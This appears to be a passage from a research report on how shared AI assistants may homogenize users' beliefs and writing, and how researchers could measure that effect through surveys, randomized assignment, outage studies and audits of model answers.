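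To measure the diversity of users' messages, they take random pairs of concepts, u and v, and find the smallest branch that contains both:

D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T(u,v)|) / log |T|

|T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |T(u,v)| is the number in that smallest branch. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If only the whole tree contains both members of every pair, the average ratio is 1 and D is 1. If every pair fits within a branch of 1,000 concepts, the ratio is 1,000 and D is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0.

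The trend in diversity turned downward around each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Over the whole year, diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that people may have been finding more uses for the models.

A changing user base could also explain some of the results. New users may have arrived with different interests, or people may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other. To reduce this problem, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the updates. Diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

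Even a real fall after an update would not show that there is a feedback loop. A new version might refuse more questions about religion, for example, and users might stop asking them. The measure also records only which subjects people mention, so two users who both ask about abortion look similar even if one wants to ban it and the other doesn't. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomized experiments, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

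### Whether people's writing has converged

The evidence on writing is more extensive, but it conflicts. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Vocabulary became more varied, though it should have narrowed if AI were making authors write alike. Papers did come to share more phrasing, but this began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by 2026 the amount they shared was back at its historical level.

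Other studies have found that AI assistance makes people's writing more alike. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. *SlopBench* (2026) describes research by Sourati and colleagues on 880,000 texts, which found that writing assistants reduced differences in complexity and made individual authors harder to recognize. In its own tests, however, *SlopBench* found every model's writing more diverse than the human texts used for comparison, so the result depends partly on what researchers measure and compare.

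The type of writing probably matters too. Participants in an experiment may all get ideas for the same short story from the same model, whereas conference authors write about different research, edit for months and use a range of tools. The conference also grew 24-fold over the period, and new authors and subjects could have hidden some convergence among the existing ones.

Counts of words typical of AI are an incomplete measure of its influence. At the conference, such words peaked around 2024 and then became less common. Kosch and colleagues cite evidence that some of them fell out of use elsewhere once people recognized them as signs of AI, so a decline doesn't necessarily mean that authors rely on AI less. They also cite a study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that similar words became more common in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release, so people were apparently picking up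 the vocabulary themselves rather than just pasting it from a chatbot. But someone can start saying "delve" without adopting a model's opinions, and these studies did not measure what the writers or speakers believed.

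## How transmission could be measured

Researchers can count words in papers and speeches without asking anyone's permission. To measure beliefs, they have to ask people what they think, at least twice, and know which assistant those people used in between. They would then need to estimate three quantities:

1. how far users' average belief shifts because of the assistant
2. how much the spread between users' beliefs changes
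3. how much of the difference between people's beliefs depends on which model they use

An audit of a model's answers can't measure any of these three quantities. The shift in the average also depends on how far users accept the model's answers, and the change in spread depends on where users started and how far the model adapts its answers to them. The third quantity depends on who uses which model, which auditors don't record. Audits are still necessary, because without them a researcher who saw beliefs move couldn't tell whether they had moved toward the model's own leaning.

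The third quantity is closest to what the Canadian studies measured, but it is easy to misread. The table shows this quantity for the earlier example, in which savers with an uptake of 0.3 consulted advisors whose leanings typically differed by 10 points.

| Advisors | Typical error in the average view (points) | Share of differences between savers explained by their advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent human advisors | 0.04 | 4% |
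| Three assistants, uncorrelated leanings | 2.0 | 2% |
| Three assistants, correlation of 0.6 | 2.6 | 1% |
| One assistant | 3.0 | 0% |

The share falls as the error that users have in common grows. If everyone uses the same model, the model can't explain any of the differences between them, however far it has moved them all. So a low share isn't evidence that assistants have little influence.

### The advisor regression applied to AI

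The regression that separated Canadian advisors from their clients needs few changes:

belief of user i at time t = effect of i's traits + user effect + time effect + model effect + remainder

Because the formula includes a user effect, the traits only need to include things that change, such as income. The time effect captures whatever moves everyone's beliefs in a given week. The model effect is what users of the same model still share after accounting for the other terms. Each version of a model, rather than each brand, should have its own effect because companies replace versions often.

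People choose their assistants, and Törnberg and colleagues found that Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude. The user effect removes constant differences between users, but not changes in a user's views. If someone becomes more conservative and then switches to Grok, the regression will count the change as an effect of Grok. Linnainmaa and colleagues avoided this problem by studying clients whose advisor had died, retired or left. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an employer replacing the assistant it pays for, or a phone maker changing the default one, since neither decision depends on an individual user's views. No published study appears to have used such a switch to measure beliefs.

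A model can also change while its users stay the same. If an update reaches all of them in the same week, its effect can be separated from those of the week's other events only by comparison with another group, such as users of a different model. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50 to 54 among users of an updated assistant and from 48 to 51 among users of an unchanged one. The week's events then account for 3 points and the update for 1, provided both groups would have moved by the same amount without the update. That assumption is doubtful for political beliefs when one group is more conservative, because it may react differently to the same news.

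There are also far fewer assistants than there were advisors. With only five assistants, anything else that one assistant's users have in common becomes part of its estimated effect, whereas an odd event affecting one advisor's clients hardly matters among thousands of advisors. Like advisor effects, model effects don't capture leanings that all the assistants share, unless the study includes people who use no assistant.

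### Assigning people to assistants

To keep people's own choice of assistant from biasing the results, researchers could randomly assign each participant an assistant to use for several weeks and ask about their beliefs before and after. The difference between the groups' averages would show the effect of the models' different leanings, and comparing the spread within each group would show whether one model makes its users more alike. To detect the effect of leanings that the models share, researchers would also need a group without an assistant, although comparing against that group would also pick up any other effect of having an assistant.

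Existing experiments have parts of this design. *DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and asked their views on policy proposals before and after. It then compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length. But each participant had only one conversation, of two to ten messages. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had participants talk to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They all used ChatGPT, though, and the researchers varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke. As its title suggests, people may also react differently to an assistant they are given than to one they pick.

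*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial, which has not been run. It would divide 600 to 900 people into three groups: one with no assigned assistant, one with an ordinary assistant, and one with the same assistant instructed to present several perspectives. The trial would measure their political views at the start, after three months and after six. The main risks the proposal lists are that people may not use the assistant they are given and that people in the control group may use one of their own. The trial would also test only one model, so it couldn't compare the leanings of different assistants.

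The number of participants needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Let d be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (*80% power*) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, a study needs about

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Shu and colleagues found an effect of about d = 0.14 when they compared GPT-4o's ordinary summaries with Wikipedia's. The table shows what a study would need to detect that effect and a smaller one.

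| d | People per group | If earlier answers predict later ones well (correlation 0.8) | If only half of each group's members follow their assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 800 | 290 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 | 25,100 |

Asking participants about their beliefs beforehand greatly reduces the number a study needs, because most of the differences between people are there from the start and researchers can subtract them. Poor compliance can undo this saving. If half of the people in each group ignore their assignment and behave as they would have anyway, the measured effect halves and the study needs four times as many people. The six-month proposal has 200 to 300 people per group. With good measurements of prior beliefs and full compliance, it could detect an effect of about 0.14 to 0.17, but it would probably miss anything much smaller.

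Detecting changes in the spread of beliefs requires large samples. If beliefs follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, detecting a 5% fall in their standard deviation takes about 3,000 people per group. With 800 per group, a study could reliably detect only a fall of about 9% or more.

### Estimating uptake from many issues

Instead of comparing groups on one question, researchers can ask each person about many issues, measure the model's position on each, and fit a line for each issue:

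change in belief = constant + w × (model's position − user's earlier belief)

If people who started 40 points from the model moved 12 points toward it, and people who started 20 points away moved 6, the slope is 0.3, which estimates uptake. Researchers should take the model's position from the answers users received. If they use its default position instead and the model accommodates its users, the slope will be lower than w, because the advice was closer to the users' views than the researchers assumed.

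Researchers who use this method without a control group can mistake noise in people's survey answers for the model's influence. Someone who happens to give an unusually low answer the first time will probably give a higher one the second time, which looks like movement toward the model. If the correlation between people's answers on two occasions is 0.8, the slope will be about 0.2, as large as the uptake Burn-Murdoch assumed, even if nobody has spoken to the model.

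Randomly assigning people to models with different positions avoids this. If two models' answers on an issue differ by 20 points and their users' later views differ by 6, w is 0.3. Noise in the earlier answers does not bias this estimate. But when models lean the same way, their answers differ little, which makes w hard to estimate. Aldahoul and colleagues came close to this design, but they recorded only whether people supported each policy. Nobody appears to have estimated w across many issues for people using the assistants they normally use.

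### Staggered updates

A company could give a new version to a random half of its users a month before the other half. Any difference in belief that emerged between the two groups during that month would be due to the new version, but not necessarily to its leaning, because a faster or more pleasant model also gets more use. The design would also fail if many people in the second half used the new version elsewhere.

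Outside researchers have to study model updates as they happen. Qiu and colleagues did this with the WildChat conversations, but they measured which subjects people raised, not their opinions. Researchers can similarly study a website that adds an AI tool on a known date. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied one such case, but it measured petitions and their outcomes rather than beliefs.

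### ChatGPT outages and the stock market

When an assistant suddenly stops working, researchers can compare what people do with and without it. The best evidence so far on whether a shared assistant makes people act alike outside an experiment comes from investors. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. They lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. The study compared trading during each outage with trading in the same stocks at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

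During ChatGPT outages, small investors traded 5.6% less by volume. Stocks also moved together less, with a single common factor explaining 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at normal times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, and company-specific volatility fell by 12.1%. This is the pattern to expect if ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas at the same time. The study also reports more disagreement among investors during outages, but its measure of disagreement was unusually heavy trading in a stock, not investors' stated opinions.

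News could have caused some of these differences, so the study repeated the analysis of trading activity without days when a company had news and without outages that coincided with major economic announcements. The results barely changed. The study also ran the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier and found no significant effect. OpenAI's reports gave the causes of 11 outages, such as software bugs and power failures, and none had an obvious link to the stock market. The sample has more than 1.5 million observations, but they all come from 21 outages, so the results are less certain than that number suggests.

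Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that individual trades moved prices less during outages and that returns varied less. It attributes these declines to a loss of informed trading, and it found that ChatGPT made prices more informative in the long run. In a more recent study, Xiaoxue He found similar declines but attributes them to fewer correlated mistakes, because small investors' selling tended to move prices in ways that later reversed, and this pattern was weaker during outages.

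Both studies could be right, since the first covers all investors when ChatGPT was new and the second covers small investors over a longer period. Cheng also told Lee that the benefits came from a fairly small number of users and might not last if everyone used the same tool, since there would then "only be one voice in the market".

Neither study had data on who had used ChatGPT, what they had asked or what they believed. Some investors may have switched to Claude or Gemini during the outages, which would make ChatGPT's effect look smaller than it is. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that uses outages of all three, which should help with this problem.

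A more basic limit of outages is that they interrupt new advice but leave people's existing beliefs in place. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, reports that cryptocurrency trading programs that were already running carried on at close to their normal rate when an AI provider went down. A saver who adopted a view from a model last month will likewise still hold it during an hour's outage. Outage studies can therefore show that investors act together on new advice, but not that an assistant has changed what they believe.

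### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A national ban lasts longer. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, and several studies compared Italians with people in other countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around censorship rose, which probably explains some of the recovery. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 programmers and had a more mixed result. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

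*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial forecasts became less accurate during the ban. Xiaoxue He's paper cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues (2025), in which the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. This correlation is probably between the stocks within one person's portfolio, so the finding may not contradict the outage results. ChatGPT could help each investor diversify and still lead different investors to buy the same stocks.

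None of these studies measured beliefs. A future ban could be used to measure them only if a survey was already under way in both countries. Even then, the people most attached to an assistant would be the most likely to get around the ban, and news of the ban might itself change people's views of AI. The release of a new assistant raises similar difficulties. University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that small investors' trades became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but much else changed in the markets around that time.

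### Keeping a record of the answers

All these designs require knowing what answers people were getting from the models at the time, and nobody can reconstruct this later. Companies retire old versions. Researchers can keep a copy of a model with public weights, but the answers people saw also depended on that day's system prompt, filters, search results and the user's saved memories. Yamin and colleagues ran into this problem with ChatGPT Health. Metaxa and Engler point out that anyone who wants to study how assistants affected an election must start asking them questions before the vote.

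The largest collection of this kind covers the 2024 US presidential election. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, sent more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports a total of more than 16 million answers. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. Some questions depended on the news, but others, such as how the election process works, had answers that should stay the same, so changes in those answers probably came from the model.

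They found several abrupt changes. One in GPT-4o's answers on October 2 matched an update that OpenAI had announced. Another, on September 3, appeared in several Claude and GPT models and has no known explanation. Since it affected two companies' models on the same day, the researchers' own software may have been responsible. Future researchers could check for this by sending the same questions to a model stored on their own computers, since that model shouldn't change. The September change was mild. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, began to apologize before declining to predict the result. The method measured how similar answers were in meaning and wording, so an abrupt change doesn't necessarily mean that a model's leaning changed.

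AI Watchman, the project behind Metaxa and Engler's findings on refusals, uses a still simpler method. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and records which pages they refuse to repeat (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). Each round took about ten days, so the researchers ran one every two weeks. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects sensitive in China.

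Some of its best-known results rest on small numbers. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in September 2025, but the increase came from two pages. When the researchers then tested GPT-4.1 more thoroughly, it refused one page on anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 attempts, although it had repeated that page in the regular check. A single attempt can easily miss such a tendency, and Metaxa and Engler now recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times.

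Asking each question many times is expensive. Cen and colleagues' project cost about $45,000, including free credits from OpenAI and Google, and asking every question 20 times would have cost around $900,000 at the same prices. A smaller set of questions would be enough for most purposes, provided users were asked the same questions in a survey.

Both projects also tested models through the developer interface rather than the apps that people use. Cen and colleagues explain that the apps limited the number of questions and adapted to earlier chats, so using them would have required new accounts every day. Dai and colleagues approximated ChatGPT by combining the model with OpenAI's separate content filter. Neither approach captures what an assistant tells someone who has used it for a year.

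### What only developers can measure

A developer knows which version of its model each person used, what they asked and how the model answered. It can also hold back an update or switch off memory for a random group of users. Outsiders can do none of this at scale. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that companies own much of the data on real use, and that other researchers rely on transcripts people shared publicly or donated. People who donate conversations may not be typical users, and they may leave out their most personal conversations.

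*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records of questions that investors had put to one of China's largest AI platforms, more than 1.7 million of them according to HEC Paris. User fixed effects explained most of the variation in the answers' attributes, so the answers depended heavily on who was asking, presumably because people ask such different questions. A standard set of audit questions would miss this variation. Over time, users' questions also took on more of the financial vocabulary in earlier answers, a small sign of influence that only the platform could observe.

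Developers' records are incomplete too, because they don't show what users believe, how they vote or what other assistants they consult. To find out, a company could ask a random sample of users a short question before and after a model update. It might not need to ask about financial decisions, because some ChatGPT users have connected their bank accounts, and OpenAI could in principle compare the advice they received with their later transactions.

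Privacy concerns rule out some of these measurements, but fewer than companies might suggest. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and political opinions, so linking people's conversations to their survey answers would usually require explicit consent. The six-month proposal would limit what researchers collect by recording only the topics people ask about. It would also store names separately and let participants stop the logging at any time. A developer could run the regression on its own computers and publish only averages for large groups, while an outside researcher checks the code. An experiment that changed political advice would be harder to justify, even with consent.

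### What the law requires

As of late 2026, no law or regulator appears to require developers to measure how their assistants affect users' beliefs. The American rules for government purchases come closest to requiring regular measurement of leanings, but they cover assistants' answers rather than the effects on users. In August, Metaxa and Engler reported that a review of state laws on AI and elections had found proposals on misinformation from chatbots, but none had passed. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the largest models to reduce the risk of harmful manipulation. A developer might measure persuasion as part of that work, but an unintended leaning in ordinary advice would not clearly count as manipulation.

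Researchers who try to collect the missing data themselves may face legal trouble, since some social media companies have taken action against people who studied them. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect those who audit or monitor AI models and study their users. They also doubt that companies will share data voluntarily for long, because social media companies have often restricted access after promising it. Legal protection would still not give outsiders the records of who received which answers.
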